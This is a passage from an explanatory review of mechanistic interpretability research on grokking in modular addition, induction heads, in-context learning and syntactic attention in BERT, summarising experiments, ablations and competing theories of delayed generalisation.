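With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads its neighbours by 0.38. With both frequencies, it leads them by 1.60.

In addition modulo 113, a single frequency would barely distinguish the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

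Attention heads can do the multiplication required in the second step because they multiply information by shares of attention. In two of the four heads, both the shares and the information varied as waves of the same frequency, so the heads' output contained the products used in the identities. The other two heads mainly made the waves larger.

### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns in the weights. The input weights had significant strength at only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used 5 of those 6. Sines and cosines at these 5 frequencies approximated the weights connecting the neurons to the logits with an error below 0.55%.

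The neurons' activity also matched the formulas. In the combinations of neurons that the output weights use, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) accounted for 93–98% of the variation. A sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

These patterns could still have been by-products of some other method, so the most important evidence comes from the ablations, which all support the same mechanism. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70%. Removing the ten directions in neuron activity that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

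Four more networks, with the same design but different random seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed from seed to seed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats the choice of frequencies as a lottery that depends on the random starting weights. Waves can solve the task, but that doesn't mean training must find them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to explain why it does, using the statistics of the training examples.

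### What happened during the wait

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change inside a network before its performance visibly jumps:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing everything from the logits except the five key frequencies. It is low when the circuit can do the task by itself.
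- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. It is low when the network can reproduce the training answers without the circuit, from memory.

The two measures divide the run into three periods:

| Period | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
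| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 steps, the training and test losses barely changed while the network came to depend less on stored answers and more on the circuit, even for examples it had already memorised. The test loss dropped only in the third period, as weight decay removed what was left of the stored answers.

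The test loss, which depends on the probability the network assigns to the right answer on unseen examples, also dropped suddenly, so the scoring did not create the jump in the score. But the mechanism had been growing for most of the run.

A simple calculation shows how steady growth can have a sudden effect. Suppose that, for an unseen pair, memorisation adds 10 to the logit of one wrong answer and the circuit adds g to the logit of the right one. Ignoring the other answers, the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(10−g)). This stays below 1% as g grows from 0 to 5, but rises from 12% to 88% as g grows from 8 to 12. The loss in this example would fall steadily from the start, however, whereas the real test loss stayed high until cleanup, so removing the stored answers must be part of the explanation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to related mathematical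 operations, likewise describes the memorised solution as noise that hinders the general one.

The circuit formed slowly, but during cleanup the total size of the weights fell faster than before, and the weights became concentrated in a few frequencies quite quickly.

Another drawback is that Nanda and colleagues could compute restricted loss for earlier checkpoints only in retrospect, because they found the key frequencies in the finished network. One variant avoids this by removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest loss, but it still requires knowing that the algorithm uses waves. Neither version predicts when the jump will come. The idea of a progress measure came from earlier work by Barak and colleagues, who found hidden progress in networks learning a different task.

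### Why the stored answers give way

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the switch to weight decay. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by making the correct logits larger. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Training with weight decay therefore strengthens an efficient circuit and weakens an inefficient one, even when both give the right answer on every training example.

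Memorising more examples takes more weight, while a general algorithm takes the same amount however many examples there are. Suppose that storing one answer took 1 unit of weight and the circle algorithm took 2,000. Memorising would take less weight than the algorithm for 1,000 examples and more for 3,000. Varma and colleagues call the point where the two are equal, here 2,000 examples, the critical dataset size. Grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn. In a small simulation, the test loss never fell when they made the general circuit less efficient, and it fell without delay when the network learned both circuits equally fast.

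The theory also made predictions that the team could test on addition modulo 113:

- **Efficiency.** Networks that had to memorise random answers needed larger weights as the number of examples grew. Networks that used the general algorithm did not.
- **Ungrokking.** The team took a network with perfect test accuracy and continued training it on a small subset of the examples. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to where this happened, as the theory predicts.
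- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and a network might improve late but only partly. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least 6 clearly ended this way. One of them stopped at 83% test accuracy.

Ungrokking is the most impressive of these results because nobody had reported it before and it would be hard to explain if a general solution were stable once learned. Semi-grokking is weaker support for the theory because it was rare and the theory predicted only that it could happen.

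The main weakness of this explanation is that it relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their million-step run. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or a substitute such as dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, weakly favours efficient circuits even without weight decay. They also leave open why the network learns the general circuit more slowly.

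### Why the circuit forms late

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) suggest why the network is slow to generalise. A network can fit its training examples with very small changes to its weights. Its output is then f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀), where x is the input, w₀ the starting weights and w the current ones. In this "lazy" regime, the features the network computes from its input stay close to their random starting state, and training only changes how they combine. These features may be good enough for memorising sums but work poorly on new ones. In the "rich" regime, the features themselves change. On this account, grokking occurs when a network first fits the examples lazily and learns useful features only later.

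The theory implies that making a network less lazy should shorten the delay. Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant, α. If α is large, tiny adjustments to the weights are enough to fit the training examples, so the features hardly change. In a one-layer transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues, raising α made the delay longer and lowering it to 0.15 made the delay almost disappear. Kumar and colleagues also found that a network trained on addition modulo 23 without weight decay grokked even though its weights grew during training, which rules out shrinking weights as a general cause.

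The two theories mostly explain different things. Kumar and colleagues explain why useful features can arrive late. Varma and colleagues explain why a general circuit replaces stored answers when both fit the examples, and why a smaller dataset can reverse this. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), a mathematical analysis, is compatible with both. It describes a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift towards the rich one, with weight decay able to trigger or speed up the transition. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal role of weight size unclear.

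Researchers can create and remove the delay by changing the training conditions, which suggests that those conditions cause it. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified networks, describes grokking as a special case of what happens when training starts from a badly chosen point.

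Generalization can also be delayed in models where no circuit could form. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has no internal features to learn. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it occurs in ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) and calculated how the length of the delay depends on the training settings. Such a model can have more weights than its training examples determine. The undetermined part of the starting weights causes errors only on new inputs, and weight decay removes it slowly.

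Conversely, when Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs, their networks generalised without a delay and still used the Fourier algorithm. Delayed generalisation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a new internal algorithm. In modular addition, the evidence for such an algorithm comes from the weights and the ablations.

### Two algorithms for the same sums

In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, every network that used weight decay and generalised had learned some version of the Fourier algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found more variety by changing the design slightly. They worked modulo 59 and used the name "Clock" for the algorithm described above. One of their networks had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight, so its heads could not multiply in the way the Clock requires. It still reached perfect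 accuracy, using a method they called the Pizza.

The Pizza also starts with points on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. The midpoint lies at

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The midpoint of the points at angles wa and wb on the unit circle is cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)). The vector in this product depends only on the sum, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. Finding that line gives the answer, much like finding which slice of a pizza a topping is on. The network can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ordinary neurons compute absolute values easily. The logit for candidate c at one frequency is then about |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Clock's formula multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|.

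This factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. For example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, where the neighbouring candidates score 0.14. At frequency 2, the factor for 6 + 3 is 0.90, so a second circle at that frequency can compensate for the low score on the first.

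Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. They reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with only its strongest circle and 91% with three circles.

They then varied the strength of attention between constant and normal. Networks with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm and those with strong attention the Clock, with a sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Many networks learned neither in a clean form. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles, compared with 6–12% of those with two to four layers, though the test for a circle was strict. Nobody has fully explained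 the other arrangements, which include lines and more complicated curves.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. In a network that adds modulo 59, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to some number also responds to numbers about 4 away, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several groups together leave only one. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which the remainders from several suitable divisions identify a number. Both descriptions can be right, though a network's perfect score doesn't show which calculation it uses. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires distinguishing the Clock from the Pizza, but what they share may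 be enough for comparing many networks.

### Beyond modular addition

The circle method also appears outside transformers that process symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in an image-generating network that draws the answer to a modular sum, and finds the same trigonometric identities inside it. But the method depends on the circular structure of the task, and large language models need not do ordinary arithmetic this way. Even small changes to the task can affect grokking, which became weaker in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) as the number of inputs to add rose from two to five.

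Grokking also needs limited data. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on ordinary five-digit addition with new examples at every step, training and test loss fell together. With only 700 examples, test loss again fell later than training loss. Large language models see most of their training text about once, so it is not obvious whether they grok during pretraining, the main stage of training on general text.

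In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low, then matched groups of texts with similar benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense and science. Performance on the questions improved some time after loss on the matching texts had levelled off. The delay differed between groups, so the whole model did not begin to generalise at once. OLMoE sends each input through a selection of specialised parts, called experts. After memorisation, different inputs followed more similar routes through the experts, and this similarity closely tracked benchmark accuracy.

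These results are suggestive, but they are much weaker evidence than the modular-addition work. With at most ten checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. The experiment also didn't test whether the routing changes caused the improvement. Low loss on text a model has seen once may already reflect generalisation, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that the OLMoE study fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone.

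Muckatira and colleagues trained small language models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, for 2,000 steps and tested their grammar. For example, a model had to give "Raymond is selling this sketch" a higher probability than "Raymond is selling this sketches". They split the test items by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch", appeared word for word in the training text. In the main 60-million-parameter model, accuracy reached 80% 100 to 900 steps earlier for phrases in the training text than for the others, across five kinds of grammar. A continuous measure of how strongly the model favored the correct sentence mostly rose over the same period as accuracy, so the improvement wasn't an artifact of the scoring.

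The five kinds came from a set of 67, after the team excluded those that models learned too early, too late or without a clear lag. There may also be a more ordinary explanation than grokking. Phrases that appear in the training text tend to contain more common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words first without memorising anything. The comparison with random groups of the same size doesn't rule this out. The team also counted any appearance during the 2,000 steps, so some phrases in the "seen" group may have first appeared in the text after the model had started getting them right.

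Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect less dramatic delays before language models generalize. Modular addition has two kinds of solution, one quick to learn but inefficient and the other slow to learn but efficient, with nothing in between. Language requires spelling, grammar, facts and much else, and the circuits for these probably vary widely in efficiency and in how fast they form. Many small transitions at different times would then add up to a smooth curve.

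## What changes inside a language model when it suddenly gains an ability?

Most transitions during a language model's training are too small to show in its overall loss. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found an exception in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Early in training, models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and induction heads form in the same short period. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, linked another steep drop in loss to attention heads that follow grammatical relations. Interventions support a causal link in both cases, but the evidence on induction heads is strongest in very small models, and the ability they explain turned out to be narrower than it first seemed.

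### How two heads complete a pattern

In an induction circuit, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before, and an induction head in a later layer searches these records. Suppose each word in the text "Mira Okoro met Sam and Mira" is one token. At the final "Mira", the induction head computes a query, a list of numbers that here represents "Mira". It compares the query with a key at each earlier position, computed from the previous-token head's record there. The key at "Okoro" matches best, so the head puts most of its attention on that position, copies "Okoro" and raises its logit.

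One layer of ordinary attention can't do this. A head in the first layer could match the final "Mira" with the earlier one, but copying from there would only produce "Mira" again. The head can't match "Mira" to the position of "Okoro" because that position doesn't yet contain any information about the token before it.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore tested for induction heads with a sequence of random tokens repeated once. A head counts as an induction head if, during the second copy, it attends to the token that followed the current token in the first copy and makes that token more probable.

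### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues calculated an in-context learning score by subtracting a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text from its average loss on the 50th. (They sometimes subtract in the opposite order, which changes only the sign.) If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is 0.4, which means that the model typically gives the correct token about e^0.4, or 1.5, times as much probability at the later position.

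"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters. In models with at least two layers, the in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. The paper also gives an earlier range of 1 to 3 billion tokens for its small models. In the large models, the transition ended within about the first 1–2% of training. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models formed no induction heads, and their scores stayed low.

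A loss curve normally flattens as training goes on, but in this window it briefly became steeper, which happened nowhere else in the run. Olsson and colleagues used the opening of a Harry Potter novel to check which predictions had changed. After the transition, a model was much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name reappeared. It was worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This new error is good evidence for copying, since a general improvement in language skill would be unlikely to cause it.

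Threshold metrics can't explain the jump, because the score is calculated directly from the loss. However, the score is a strange measure of ability because it is the difference between two losses. It ended up at about 0.4 in both two-layer models and the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger models predicted tokens better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so that advantage cancelled out in the subtraction. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a constant score could also hide a change of mechanism later in training.

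### Cause in small models, correlation in large ones

Induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because some third change produces both. For example, a model might learn a general way to pass information between layers, which would make many other circuits possible too. The timing is also known much less precisely for large models. Olsson and colleagues had 200 checkpoints for each small model but only 14 or 15 for each large one, and the number of training steps mostly doubled from one checkpoint to the next. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens spans one doubling, so it contained only about one checkpoint.

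They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In the modified models, the key at each position was a mixture of that token's own key and the previous token's key:

new key at position j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

The model learned a separate mixing share s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With such keys, the position of "Okoro" carries information about "Mira" without another head, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models do not go through the transition because they cannot match on the previous token.

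Ablations gave the most direct evidence. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score. Ablating most other heads raised the score, probably because it damaged ordinary prediction and left more room for context to help. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated part of the work on two-layer models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with a perfect "look one token back" pattern recovered 99% of the performance lost by ablating the head. Replacing the induction head's attention with a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and extending the rule to also match on the last two tokens added 10 points. The textbook description therefore covers most, but not all, of what an induction head does.

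Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The researchers ran no ablations on the large models, but they did look there for induction heads that did more than literal copying. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that should come next in the other language. Another worked on lines that each paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for the type of pair. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, compared with about 25% for an even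 spread. Both heads also passed the random-token test. These examples make it plausible that induction heads contribute to more abstract in-context learning, but a few chosen heads can't show how much of that learning induction heads account for.

### The parts of the circuit that a network must learn

An induction circuit is useless until several of its parts work. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how these parts affect learning by fixing some of them in working form from the start of training. This method, which they call clamping, tests what delays learning, unlike an ordinary ablation, which tests what a finished network needs.

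In one experiment, two-layer transformers received two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a third image showing one of the same characters. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them didn't help. The networks first reached 50% accuracy by choosing between the two labels in the sequence. After a plateau, accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

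The team then allowed only one induction head and clamped different parts of the circuit:

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Jump lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar jump |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Jump lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a jump lasting about 50,000 steps |
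| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth improvement |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth improvement |

Matching and copying each improved more or less smoothly when everything else already worked. The jump came from having to learn interdependent parts together, an idea that theories of stepwise learning formalize. The result for copying was surprising because most earlier work had treated copying as easy and focused on how the attention head finds the right position.

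The same method showed why some datasets delay the jump. More kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels slowed the learning of copying but not matching. Final accuracy alone would have shown the same delay in both cases.

These networks also showed that a small effect from ablating one head is weak evidence that the head does nothing. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. But the strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and so did the other heads together. Each head could also learn the task alone, though more slowly than the full set.

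In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) mathematically analysed a modified transformer trained on an even simpler task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found in experiments that three of those dimensions account for the induction head. For long contexts, the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. This may not hold in full-size language models, which have many other circuits and train on much more varied text.

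### Training data that reward using the context

Singh and colleagues designed their data so that only in-context learning could succeed. With ordinary text, a model can also rely on facts stored in its weights, such as when it predicts "Paris" after "the capital of France is". In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which kinds of data lead a network to use the context when both strategies would work.

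The researchers trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled character images followed by one unlabelled image. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or copy them from the context. Two tests distinguished these strategies. The first used new characters with randomly assigned labels, so the network could find the correct label only in the context. In the second, the unlabelled character was familiar but did not appear in the context, so the network had to rely on memory.

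Several properties of the data favoured in-context learning:

- **Clustering.** A character that appeared in a sequence tended to appear several times. Names in a news story are clustered in the same way.
- **Many rare classes.** Raising the number of kinds of character from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800, made each one rarer and memorising harder.
- **Changing labels.** A character could have several possible labels, with one used consistently in each sequence, much as a word with several meanings usually keeps one meaning within a text.
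- **Variation.** Drawings of the same character by different people made memorising harder, and it suffered more than in-context learning did.

In-context learning needed both clustering and a large number of classes. In most of the experiments, networks that learned in context also memorised less. Networks did both when the frequency of a class was roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so that the second most common class appeared about half as often as the most common. Word frequencies in natural languages follow a similar pattern. These networks memorised the common characters and used the context for rare ones. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never learned in context on the same kind of data, even with matching depth and parameter counts.

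Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued most of their runs to 50 million steps, on data that had strongly favoured in-context learning. The ability peaked and then gradually disappeared as memorised labels replaced it, even though the training loss kept falling and the context always contained the answer. The same happened in networks of different depths, and with inputs taken from a language model's token representations instead of images.

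This is roughly the reverse of grokking, in which a general solution replaces stored answers. A penalty on large weights again favoured the more general solution, and at suitable strengths it kept in-context learning from fading for as long as the team trained the networks. They infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorising does. If so, the unpenalised networks drifted towards the less efficient solution, which seems to conflict with Varma and colleagues' suspicion that gradient descent weakly favours efficient circuits even without weight decay.

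Singh and colleagues suggest that the two strategies compete for limited room in the network. Wider networks kept in-context learning for longer, but they were not consistently better at it when it was the only strategy that could work. Penalising weights in the neuron layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, also slowed the loss of in-context learning, while penalising only the attention weights did not. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models. In their experiments, in-context learning faded later when the data had many rare classes or when class frequencies resembled those of words, so the fading might be slow or absent in models trained on ordinary text.

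### Few-shot performance depends on other heads

Many of the jumps reported in 2022 involved few-shot prompts, but Olsson and colleagues measured the fall in loss over a long text, which is a broader measure. In a few-shot prompt such as "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", the model can't produce "small" by literal copying, because the word doesn't appear in the prompt. It has to infer that the task is to give opposites.

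Other researchers had found attention heads that seem to carry this kind of information. Averaging the output of these heads over many prompts for one task gives a function vector. Adding the vector for opposites to a model's activity can make the model give opposites even when the prompt has no useful examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

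To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then patched in each head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. In seven of the models, none of the top 2% of heads by this measure were also in the top 2% for induction. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the two properties were correlated, since a typical function-vector head ranked above 90–95% of heads for induction.

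Because of this correlation, the team removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it much more. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had about the same effect.

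Their results for Olsson and colleagues' score were different. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as the models got larger. The score and few-shot accuracy therefore measure different abilities, and evidence about one doesn't apply to the other.

In the smallest models, neither kind of ablation changed the score much more than removing random heads did. This seems to conflict with Olsson and colleagues' strong results in small models, but the two studies used different methods. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time and kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed. Yin and Steinhardt removed groups of heads, replaced their outputs with averages, and spared the heads that scored highly on both measures. In the larger models, those spared heads may have continued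 to do some induction, which would make induction look less important than it is.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared suddenly at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads began to appear at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many function-vector heads started out as strong induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with something else, but removing those that were not strong induction heads still hurt accuracy, which counts against this explanation.

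Few-shot accuracy began to rise as induction heads formed, about 15,000 steps before function-vector heads became prominent. Induction heads may therefore have been important early on even if the finished models could do without them. Removing induction heads throughout training and checking whether function-vector heads still form would be a much better test of this than an ablation at the end of training, which can't settle the question.

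### Grammar in a masked language model

Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on grammar in BERT, a masked language model, which learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. In "The dogs near the gate bark", the verb depends on "dogs", although "gate" is closer. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in such relations, for instance by attending from a verb to its subject. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by inferring grammatical links from the heads' attention and counting how many matched a standard analysis of the sentences.

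The test of grammatical ability was BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a point for giving the correct sentence the higher score, so guessing would get 50%.

In three runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of this drop, the attention heads abruptly began to follow grammatical relations. How closely they did so then levelled off while the loss continued to fall, and scores on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, rose sharply soon afterwards. The jumps also appeared under continuous metrics, so scoring by accuracy did not create them. The attention change consistently came first, which is stronger evidence that it caused the rise in BLiMP scores than if both had happened at once, but a third change could still have caused both.

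To test for a causal link, the team added a term to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Grammatical attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
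| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the team fine-tuned each model before testing it.

Penalising grammatical attention throughout training removed the sharp rise in grammatical ability and lowered the final BLiMP score by 7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that this attention structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. That is a little too strong for the overall score, since the penalised model still reached 0.67, well above chance. They also accept that the model finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. Rewarding the structure didn't raise the final BLiMP score, and it made the model much worse in other respects.

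The effect of a delay depended on its length. With the penalty on, the loss had a separate early drop at about step 6,000, which suggests the model was learning some other useful strategy. Lifting the penalty before then made the grammatical structure appear sooner and more strongly. The model whose penalty ended at step 3,000 had a slightly but significantly lower loss at step 100,000 than the ordinary model, although the advantage faded with longer training. Penalties that lasted well beyond step 6,000 delayed and weakened the structure, and when they lasted long enough, its sudden rise disappeared. Lifting the penalty during the early drop gave the worst results.

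Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the two strategies compete and that the model has to learn grammatical attention within a limited period. The 3,000-step result is consistent with competition, but they don't identify the other strategy's mechanism.

### Comparing the two causal claims

The case for induction heads is stronger where it applies. Researchers know what each head in the circuit computes, can replace its attention with a simple rule, and can make the transition happen earlier by changing the architecture. They have also found which parts delay learning. But the most detailed evidence comes from models with only a few layers, and the clamping experiments used artificial data. The ablations establish an effect only on the in-context learning score, which is a poor guide to few-shot ability.

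Chen and colleagues intervened while a 12-layer model was learning from books and Wikipedia, so their evidence bears more directly on how an ability forms in ordinary training. But their intervention was cruder. The words linked to a verb or noun often help predict it in ways beyond grammar, so penalizing attention to them may remove more than grammatical information. The team also did not trace how the heads' output leads to a correct choice of verb. Across ordinary runs with different seeds, stronger grammatical attention was not associated with better performance. The experiment shows that interfering with this attention harms grammatical learning, but it does not establish that the attention heads themselves carry out the grammatical computation.

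In both cases, changes in attention were central to the sudden gain in ability. Baherwani and colleagues patched between Pythia checkpoints and found evidence of the same pattern for a few elementary tasks.

### What larger models leave unexplained

Induction heads can't explain why an ability such as three-digit addition appears in a model with 175 billion parameters and not in one with 13 billion. They form in models of every size with at least two layers, at about the same point in training, and the in-context learning score ends up about the same. Function-vector heads are a better candidate, since few-shot accuracy depends on them more as models grow. But Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend in the strength of these heads with size, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The heads also strengthened gradually during training, so they don't obviously explain a sudden jump.

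It is also unclear how far findings about small circuits apply to more complex abilities. The translation and pattern-matching heads in Olsson and colleagues' largest model did more than match and copy tokens, and the team could not work out their full circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still uses induction heads as the case study for feature extraction, circuits and phase transitions. Induction heads are the best-understood example of a sudden change in a language model, but copying a token that appeared earlier is much simpler than adding numbers or answering exam questions.

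## Does the inside of a network change as suddenly as its behaviour?

Often it doesn't. The Fourier circuit for modular addition grew for thousands of steps before test accuracy rose. Researchers have since found similar progress on other tasks during plateaus, when the score or loss barely moves. In some image models, interventions could bring out an ability before ordinary prompts could. In language models, the attention heads that carry out a task can change long after performance has settled.

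### Sparse parity

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied a task in which each input is a list of n numbers, each randomly +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the numbers at k secret positions. For example, if n = 5 and the secret positions are 1 and 2, the input (−1, +1, −1, −1, +1) has the label −1. The network has to work out the secret positions from many labelled inputs. Knowing only some of the positions does not help it predict the label.

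Suppose a learner guesses which three of 50 positions determine the label, and gets two of them right. The product of the numbers at those three positions will match the label half the time, just as if all three positions were wrong. Accuracy therefore gives no hint until the whole guess is correct, and there are 19,600 possible sets of three. One would expect such a learner to search blindly, with a long plateau followed by sudden success.

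Most of the networks the team trained did have such a plateau, but their behaviour didn't fit blind search. A blind search sometimes succeeds at the start by luck, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mostly on a network's starting weights and much less on which random examples it saw. Wider networks should also have learned faster, because they could try more sets at once, but beyond a certain width extra width didn't help.

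The explanation lies in the gradient, which determines how much training changes each weight. Take a single neuron that adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1. With the simple loss that Barak and colleagues use for this example, training raises the weight on input x_i in proportion to the average of

label × x_i, counted as zero whenever the total is negative.

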